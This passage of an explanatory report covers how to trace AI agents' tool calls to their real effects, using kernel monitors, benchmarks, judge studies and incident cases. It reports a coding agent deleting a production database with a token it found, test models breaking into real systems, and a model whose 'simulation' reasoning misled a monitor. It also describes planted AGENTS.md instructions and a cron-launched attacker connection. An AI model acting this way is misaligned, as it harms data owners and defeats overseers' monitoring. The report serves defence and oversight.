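| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 |

Twenty milliseconds is the shortest interval that ExecWeave allows. Many useful commands finish faster than that, including most commands that delete a single file.

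The portable collector also can't record which process changed a file, only that the file changed during the session. So even a correct link to process 4127 wouldn't connect the call to the loss of `march.csv`. On Linux, ExecWeave can use `strace` instead, which ties file activity to a process and doesn't depend on periodic checks.

It's also unclear how much the matching rules add. A much simpler rule, which linked a command only if one process had the right program path, did equally well on Wong and Chen's test cases. They don't claim that the full version is more accurate. It is mostly useful because it labels uncertain matches as guesses.

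### Labels that travel with files

Both of these tools make the link after the event, by comparing two records. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe a system that makes it while the activity is happening. AgentLoupe also uses eBPF probes to read the agent's traffic with the model. When it detects a new prompt, it gives the process that sent the prompt a numbered label, and it keeps a table of labels in the kernel. The label then spreads by fixed rules:

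- A process that a labeled process starts gets the same label.
- A file that a labeled process writes to gets the label.
- A process that later opens or runs that file gets the label from it.
- Labels also pass between processes that communicate through network connections.

This makes a large difference when an agent's action has a delayed effect. In one test, an agent wrote a script and scheduled it to run every hour with `cron`, a standard Linux scheduler. When the script ran, it opened a connection that would give an attacker control of the machine. The script's process wasn't in the agent's process tree because `cron` had started it, and a delay of up to an hour is far outside AgentSight's window. But the script file still had its label, which passed to the process that ran the file and then to the connection, so the connection could be traced back to the agent's exchange with the model.

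In the second test, an agent in one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file that coding agents read for guidance. A second, independent session then read the file and ran the command in it. AgentLoupe gave the second session's prompt a new label and recorded its connection to the old one, so that a reader could trace the command back to the first session without treating the two sessions as one.

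A label is better evidence than a coincidence in timing because it records contact between a process and a file, but it doesn't prove that the contact affected what the process did. A backup program that opens a file written by an agent gets the agent's label even if the contents don't affect what it does next, and it may then pass the label to files it writes. AgentLoupe limits this spread with rules that block some transfers between sessions and with optional expiry times. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread when they should.

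A label can also cover more than one tool call. In the `cron` test, one chain of activity contained five exchanges with the model. If the shop's agent had started the test runner and run `cleanup.py` while working on one request, processes 4127 and 4133 could both have the same label. An investigator would learn that both came from the agent's work on that request, but not which came from the logged call.

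*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that doesn't read the model's traffic. A process or file either has a mark linking it to the agent or doesn't. In a prepared test, the mark passed from an agent's script to a file, stayed on the file when it was renamed, and passed to an independent process that read the file. This worked in all 30 runs of each of two versions on two kinds of machine. Running time increased by between 0.2% and 3.5%.

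Agent-Warden's marks can disappear, though, because it keeps them in memory. They are lost on a restart and may be lost in a severe memory shortage. Agent-Warden also has no event type for file deletion, although it records reads, writes and renames. It could therefore mark process 4127 as the agent's and still have no record that `march.csv` was deleted.

### Making the link when the command starts

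The two `cleanup.py` processes are hard to tell apart only because nobody attached an identifier to them. Linking each logged call to its process at the start is often easier than reconstructing the link later.

One way is to give each session its own container, an isolated environment whose processes the kernel keeps separate from the rest of the machine. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, ran a separate copy of `strace` inside each container. Each log therefore covered only one session, and events did not need to be matched to sessions. In a test of 30 sessions, run three at a time, none of the 8,240 recorded events ended up in the wrong session's log.

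This identifies the session but not the call, so the two `cleanup.py` processes would still be in one log. King and colleagues also say the method doesn't apply as it stands to agents that run directly on a shared machine without a wrapper, agents that were running before the monitor started, or agents built into code editors or desktop applications.

A wrapper around the shell can narrow the link to one command. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that puts each shell command in its own control group, a set of processes that Linux manages together. The wrapper's purpose is to limit how much memory each command uses, but the same grouping would work for attribution. If the wrapper saved the call's ID with the group's name, a monitor could match process 4127 and any processes it started to the logged call. The test runner would be in an earlier group.

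Trace context can also help match a call to a process. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can pass the `traceparent` value to every Bash and PowerShell command it runs. If the command produces OpenTelemetry spans, they appear under the tool call that launched it. Most ordinary commands produce no spans and ignore the value, but Linux keeps it among the process's environment variables, so a monitor that saved those variables could still use it to find the call. An agent's script could change or remove the value, so this method is weak against an attacker, though it works well with software that doesn't tamper with the value.

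### What each link proves

| | AgentSight | ExecWeave | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it makes the link | After the event | After the event | During the event |
| What a link supports | The activity came from the agent's process tree and fits the model's response | Exactly one recorded process fitted the command | A process had contact with something that led back to the agent's exchange with the model |
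| How a link can be wrong | Two similar actions happen close together | The collector missed the right process | A process opens a labeled file for unrelated reasons |
| Delayed effects outside the process tree | Not linked | Not linked | Linked, if the label survives |

None of the three papers reports how often its links are correct in ordinary work. The tests used a few prepared cases, and ExecWeave's one run with a real agent framework involved only four requests to a model. The missing accuracy figures would matter a great deal if a company used these links to assign blame automatically across thousands of calls. They matter less when investigating a single incident, because a person can examine the link and look for other candidates.

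The overhead figures are also hard to compare. ExecWeave's portable collector added a median of 409% to the shortest of three workloads, 85% to the middle one and 62% to the longest. AgentSight's highest figure was 4.9%. Some of the difference arises because ExecWeave's collector repeatedly lists processes, which is a slow way to monitor a machine, but much of it comes from the choice of task.

ExecWeave's workloads only handled files and started processes, and the shortest took 0.09 seconds without monitoring. The collector added about 0.38 seconds, including its own startup and shutdown. The same delay would add 0.3% to AgentSight's two-minute repository task. AgentSight's tasks also included waiting for a model to respond, when a monitor has little to do.

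The overhead also depends on the kind of activity. Houssel and colleagues found that one type of eBPF probe added 0.8% to processor time in a network test and 8.1% in a file test.

Bao and colleagues provide the closest thing to a fair comparison, because they ran AgentSight and AgentLoupe on the same machine, five times per task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without spreading labels | AgentLoupe |
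|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Write code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compile code | 1.7% | -0.1% | 7.7% |

Spreading the labels accounts for most of AgentLoupe's overhead, especially in the compilation task. The negative figure shows that small differences here are partly noise, since monitoring can't make a program faster. AgentSight's overhead was highest for writing code in the original study, but not in this one.

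### Tools on another machine

All of these methods monitor the machine where the software runs. If the shop's order server is on a different machine, a monitor beside the agent can record that the agent connected to it, and perhaps what the agent sent, but not the command that the order server then gave the database. Wong and Chen state this limit for both remote MCP servers and hosted models. Any further evidence has to come from the remote side, for example from the service's own audit log.

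The shop runs its own order server, so it could put a monitor there too, but the monitor would help less than it did with `cleanup.py`. A shell command usually starts a new process, while a tool server is normally one long-running process that handles calls from many agents. A `delete_orders` call may not start a new process, so a rule like ExecWeave's would have no new process to link to the call. The server's span, which trace context joins to the agent's span, would better show which call the server was handling.

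The kernel would also record the deletion only as a write to a file, because a database keeps thousands of orders in the same few files. A monitor could record that the database process wrote to its orders file at 09:14:03, but not which orders were in the part that changed, or that nine of them belonged to customers.

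## When does the gap between request and change matter?

Checking the effect of every tool call would rarely make sense. Most read-backs and monitors take effort to build and run, many calls only read data, and a person can easily undo many of the rest. The extra evidence is worth collecting when the log leaves much uncertain about what happened, when a wrong change would do serious damage, or both.

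### Which calls need more than a log

This table starts with the calls for which a reader can rely most on the log alone. A call that fits several rows belongs in the lowest one.

| Kind of call | Example | Worth adding to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `list_orders` | Usually nothing |
| Write to one record that returns its version number | Set the price of one product | An occasional spot check |
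| Write to everything that matches a filter | `delete_orders` | A list of the changed records |
| Work that finishes later | A queued batch of refunds | The final result |
| Irreversible action | An email to a customer | A check or approval before the call |
| Third-party tool with hidden code | A delivery company's booking tool | The outside company's own record |
| Shell command or code | `python cleanup.py` | A sandbox or operating system monitor |

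The gap rarely matters for reads, because they usually change nothing and the log contains the response the model received, which is nearly the whole event. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in simulated environments, lets them make any number of reads without penalty because only writes modify the environment. The exceptions are tools that do more than read, such as a PDF converter that uploads the file to an outside service.

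When a tool writes to one record and returns a version number, the log identifies the record and the version that the response describes. This works only if the tool takes its response from the stored record. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, audited 34 tools that write data in four agent benchmarks. One tool, which reserves a rental car, repeats the requested end time in its success message but never saves that time.

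A filter is worse because the log doesn't identify the affected records. But the tool has finished by the time it responds, and the count it returns gives some idea of the scale. If `delete_orders` had returned 21,200 instead of 212, someone might have noticed. Delayed work is worse still because the response arrives before the change and can't include even a reliable count.

Irreversible actions are low on the list for a different reason. The log of a sent email may be excellent, with the recipient and the full text, but it can't unsend the email. Only a check before the call can prevent the damage. This kind of mistake isn't rare in tests. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports 2,211 runs with 11 models on 201 simulated office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and 7.6% of the runs included an unauthorized change that people outside the workspace could see.

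With a third-party tool, the customer often can't read the code or query the data behind it, and may not know whether an action is reversible. Bellibatlu and colleagues could compare tools with their descriptions because the benchmarks' code was public, but a customer of a closed service can't make that comparison. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, at least 5 of the 25 tools that write data did not match their descriptions.

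Shell commands and code come last because one call can do anything listed in the rows above, and its text may not show which.

The table's order is a judgment rather than a measurement, and better tools can change it. For example, `delete_orders` would move up the table if it returned a fuller response.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage their bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database with one request to Railway, the company that hosted it. The PocketOS founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, writes that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's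 files. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send this operation:

```text
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane. The volume held the production data, and its backups appeared to be gone too. Crane restored the service from a copy that was three months old, and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

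The request looks small because it contains only one operation and one identifier, and neither "production" nor "backup" appears in it. A request to delete an empty test volume would have looked the same apart from the identifier. A reader would have needed to know which environment the volume belonged to in order to judge the request's importance. The agent hadn't checked this. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

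Railway's account confirms the request and gives more detail about its effect. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the API. A log entry from before the change and one from after it could therefore show the same operation, even though the first volume was deleted at once and the second could be recovered for 48 hours.

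The early reports of the damage were also too pessimistic. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, but that Railway also keeps separate offsite backups for disasters. Tom's Hardware quotes an April 27 post by Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data. So even someone who checked the state after the call in the dashboard would have been wrong about what was recoverable.

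A gateway for MCP calls would probably have recorded none of this, because the agent used `curl`, a command-line program, to send the request straight from its machine to Railway. The harness could have logged the command, but the log might then have included the access token.

Whether a deletion is reversible can also depend on where it happens. In a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted a group of tables with a database command asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The reply was that the cases were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway had a snapshot for that. Both losses could be equally serious for a business, but a log of the two commands wouldn't show which one Railway could reverse.

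A proposed change can also be mistaken for a completed one. In another thread, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto reported that Railway's own agent had said it erased a volume and created a new one. According to Railway's automated reply, the user's screenshots showed both changes as "Discarded", meaning that Railway had never applied them. Abdelwahab writes that this agent's destructive operations wait for the user's review.

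### Anthropic's test transcripts

Anthropic faced the same question when Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during several security tests. A misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic had complete transcripts, which contain more than a gateway log because they include the model's reasoning, but it didn't own the systems the models had entered.

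The transcripts were very useful for finding out what the models had tried to do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything. A later search found a fourth. Without the transcripts, quite possibly nobody would have discovered the break-ins.

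The effects were harder to establish. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment lists the deletion of a user account among Claude Opus 4.7's actions. When researchers replayed the run and questioned the model, it said only that its request had probably deleted a real user's record. The database that held the record would be much better evidence of whether it was deleted.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. In the incident involving an internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model itself had not noticed and described the harm. Anthropic suggests this may be because it is hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred.

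People can misread a transcript as well. Anthropic first wrote that the research model had broken into several neighboring systems. On September 10, it corrected this to say that the model had tried to enter several but had gained access to only one. Anthropic doesn't explain the mistake, but attempts and successes are easy to confuse in a record that is mostly requests.

The model's commentary made monitoring worse in another case. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. When the monitor could read this reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A plain log of calls may therefore be better evidence than a transcript that adds the model's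 explanation of what it is doing.

### How often the transcript and the state disagree

Researchers can measure the gap with benchmarks, because they can inspect everything in a simulated system after the agent finishes. Two early examples are tau-bench, which simulates customer service, and AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that both benchmarks grade the final database and the agent's last reply rather than the sequence of calls, because several sequences can correctly reach the same goal. Advani's cases of false success came from AppWorld and a successor to tau-bench.

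Newer benchmarks also check for unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (2026) copies the tables before and after each run and lists every row the agent added, deleted or modified. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state with a correct one in 507 business cases and rejects results with duplicate records or changes to unrelated objects. Unlike the shop's live database, a benchmark has no other users whose changes could confuse the comparison.

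Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared the two kinds of evidence directly. They gave the same language model one of two views of an agent's work. As a transcript judge, it read the task, the tool calls and the agent's final message. As a state judge, it could query the system the agent had worked on, but could not read the transcript. Across three sets of tasks there were 127 harmful runs on which both judges gave a verdict:

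| | Transcript judge found the harm | Transcript judge missed it |
|---|---|---|
| State judge found the harm | 66 | 33 |
| State judge missed it | 10 | 18 |

The judges disagreed on 43 of the 127 runs, or about a third. The state judge found 78% of the harms and the transcript judge 60%. Counting a run as harmful if either judge flagged it raised the share of harms found to 86%.

The size of the gap depended heavily on the tools. In tasks that used a web browser, the state judge found 21 of 22 harms and the transcript judge found only 5. In tasks that used a shell to work with files, the state judge found 39 of 44 and the transcript judge found 30. Setia and colleagues point out that a shell command, unlike a click, shows what it will do. That is true of `rm report.txt` but not of `python cleanup.py`, whose effect depends on what the script contains.

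On the remaining set, general computer tasks, the transcript judge did slightly better, catching 41 of 61 harms while the state judge caught 39. People had labeled those runs by reading transcripts, which probably favored the transcript judge. But some harms leave nothing in the state, such as when an agent follows a malicious instruction without changing anything. In another case, the state judge could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, but the transcript contained the deletion command.

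Reading the state also had drawbacks. On 86 harmless computer tasks, the state judge raised 14 false alarms and the transcript judge 6. The state judge gave no verdict on 26 of 75 browser runs. Giving both kinds of evidence to one judge did not solve the problem, because that judge investigated less, averaging 12.6 tool calls on the computer tasks, compared with 24.1 for the judge that had only the state. It's therefore better to get two separate verdicts and look into the disagreements.

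Fixed programs that inspect the state can grade tasks more accurately than a model, at least when the tasks have a clear goal. In *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people graded 120 desktop tasks. Programs that read the application's state agreed with them on 113, and a model that read the agent's actions and screenshots agreed on 95. Before Wei and colleagues corrected faults in the programs, the programs agreed with people only 85.2% of the time.

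Access to the system helps language-model judges too, but it doesn't make them reliable. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 516 recorded runs. Letting judges investigate with tools raised their scores by an average of 0.13, but the average was still only 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

A benchmark can even score a request as if it were a change. MedAgentBench tests agents on simulated medical records. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that its tool returns a message saying a write was "executed successfully", although no code in the benchmark changes the record. The benchmark's paper discloses this simplification, but the agent never receives that information. The grader accepts the success message as evidence, so the score measures whether the agent sent the right request.

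None of these studies measures the rate of disagreement in ordinary work. Researchers chose the tasks partly because they were difficult or harmful, so the one-third figure would be far too high for a company whose agents mostly update one record at a time.

### When a call log is enough

Many companies arguably need only the log, because people's questions are often about the requests themselves, and the log is the right evidence for those.

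An engineer debugging a slow or failing tool needs the arguments, the error and the duration. With those, the engineer can usually repeat the call on a test system and watch what happens. To control costs, a company needs to know which agents make the most calls and which tools take the longest. The bill may be the same whether a call changed 212 orders or none.

In an access review, reviewers check which agents used which tools, for whom, and with what permissions. They can determine this better from the log than from the database, because the log also includes denied and failed calls.

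*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests for unauthorized changes with a program that reads only the tool calls and compares each successful write with a list of changes the user had allowed. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized write. A check that looked only for the requested result would have passed all of these runs. The share falls to 4.1% without the deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent was supposed to ask a question before acting.

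*Gaia2* also checks the logged writes against the ones a correct solution needs. Its verdicts matched the labels on 98% of 450 labeled runs.

These results don't fully apply to a live system. The researchers knew the starting state and controlled the tools, so they could infer almost exactly what had changed from a logged write. *Task Success Is Not Enough* also measures whether an action was authorized, not how much harm it did. The employee had authorized the shop's agent to delete old test orders, and the logged call matched that authorization, so a reviewer reading the log would have approved the call even though it deleted nine customers' orders.

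### Where to spend a checking budget

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 writes a week, and 50 of them return a success response but have the wrong effect. The company can check 1,000 of the writes. For simplicity, assume that a check always finds a wrong effect if there is one.

If the company checks a random tenth of the writes, it will find about 5 of the 50 errors. If it instead checks the riskiest tenth, and that tenth contains 80% of the errors, it will find 40 with the same number of checks.

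The 80% is an assumption, and a real company wouldn't know its own figure at first. But the ranking doesn't have to be very good to be useful. If the tenth of writes ranked riskiest contained only 30% of the errors, checking it would still find 15, three times as many as a random sample of the same size. Targeting is worse than random checking only if that tenth contains less than a tenth of the errors.

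False alarms make targeting more valuable. Suppose the checks wrongly flagged correct writes as often as Setia and colleagues' state judge flagged harmless computer tasks, which was about 16% of the time:

| Writes checked | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Random 1,000 | 5 | About 162 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 40 | About 156 |

With random checks, only about one alarm in 33 would be real, and people would probably stop taking them seriously. With targeted checks, about one in five would be real. A simple database query should raise far fewer false alarms than a language model, so it makes sense to use a query wherever somebody can state exactly what the result should be.

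The company should not use all its checks on the riskiest writes, because it would never learn what it was missing elsewhere. Each week, it could check 900 of the riskiest writes and 100 chosen at random from the rest. If the 80% assumption is right, and the errors are spread evenly within the riskiest tenth, the 900 checks would find about 36 errors a week, and the random checks would find one every six or seven weeks. If the risk ranking were useless, the random checks would find one about every two weeks. After a few months, the company could tell the difference and would know whether to change its ranking.

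Counting errors treats them all as equal, but one deleted production volume can matter more than 40 wrong prices. A company should rank writes by the possible damage as well as the chance of an error. For irreversible writes, it should pay for a preview or an approval before the call.

The 50 errors in this example are all behind success responses, so the company would also need to check writes that failed partway.

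### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act sets a record-keeping rule for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and credit decisions. The rule would probably cover an agent that sorts job applications, but not one that deletes a shop's test orders.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping its provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organization that uses it monitor its operation. The article specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who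 verified the result.

The article doesn't mention tool calls or require a record of data before and after a change, so a log of requests and responses might satisfy it for some agents. But if an agent can make harmful changes that wouldn't appear in its log, a regulator could reasonably ask how that log helps to identify risks. The answer will depend on the system, because the law ties the level of detail to the system's intended purpose.

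Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Boomi deletes its gateway logs after 14 days by default, which would be far too short if a company relied on them to meet this requirement.

These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists record-keeping among the obligations that the Commission proposed to postpone, and the amendments are now law. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III will take effect on December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products follow in 2028. Some companies have earlier obligations under other laws. The delay did not affect DORA, which covers the digital resilience of financial firms, or NIS2, which covers cybersecurity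 in important industries (Dumbris, *The EU AI Act Article 12 Deadline Just Moved*, 2026).
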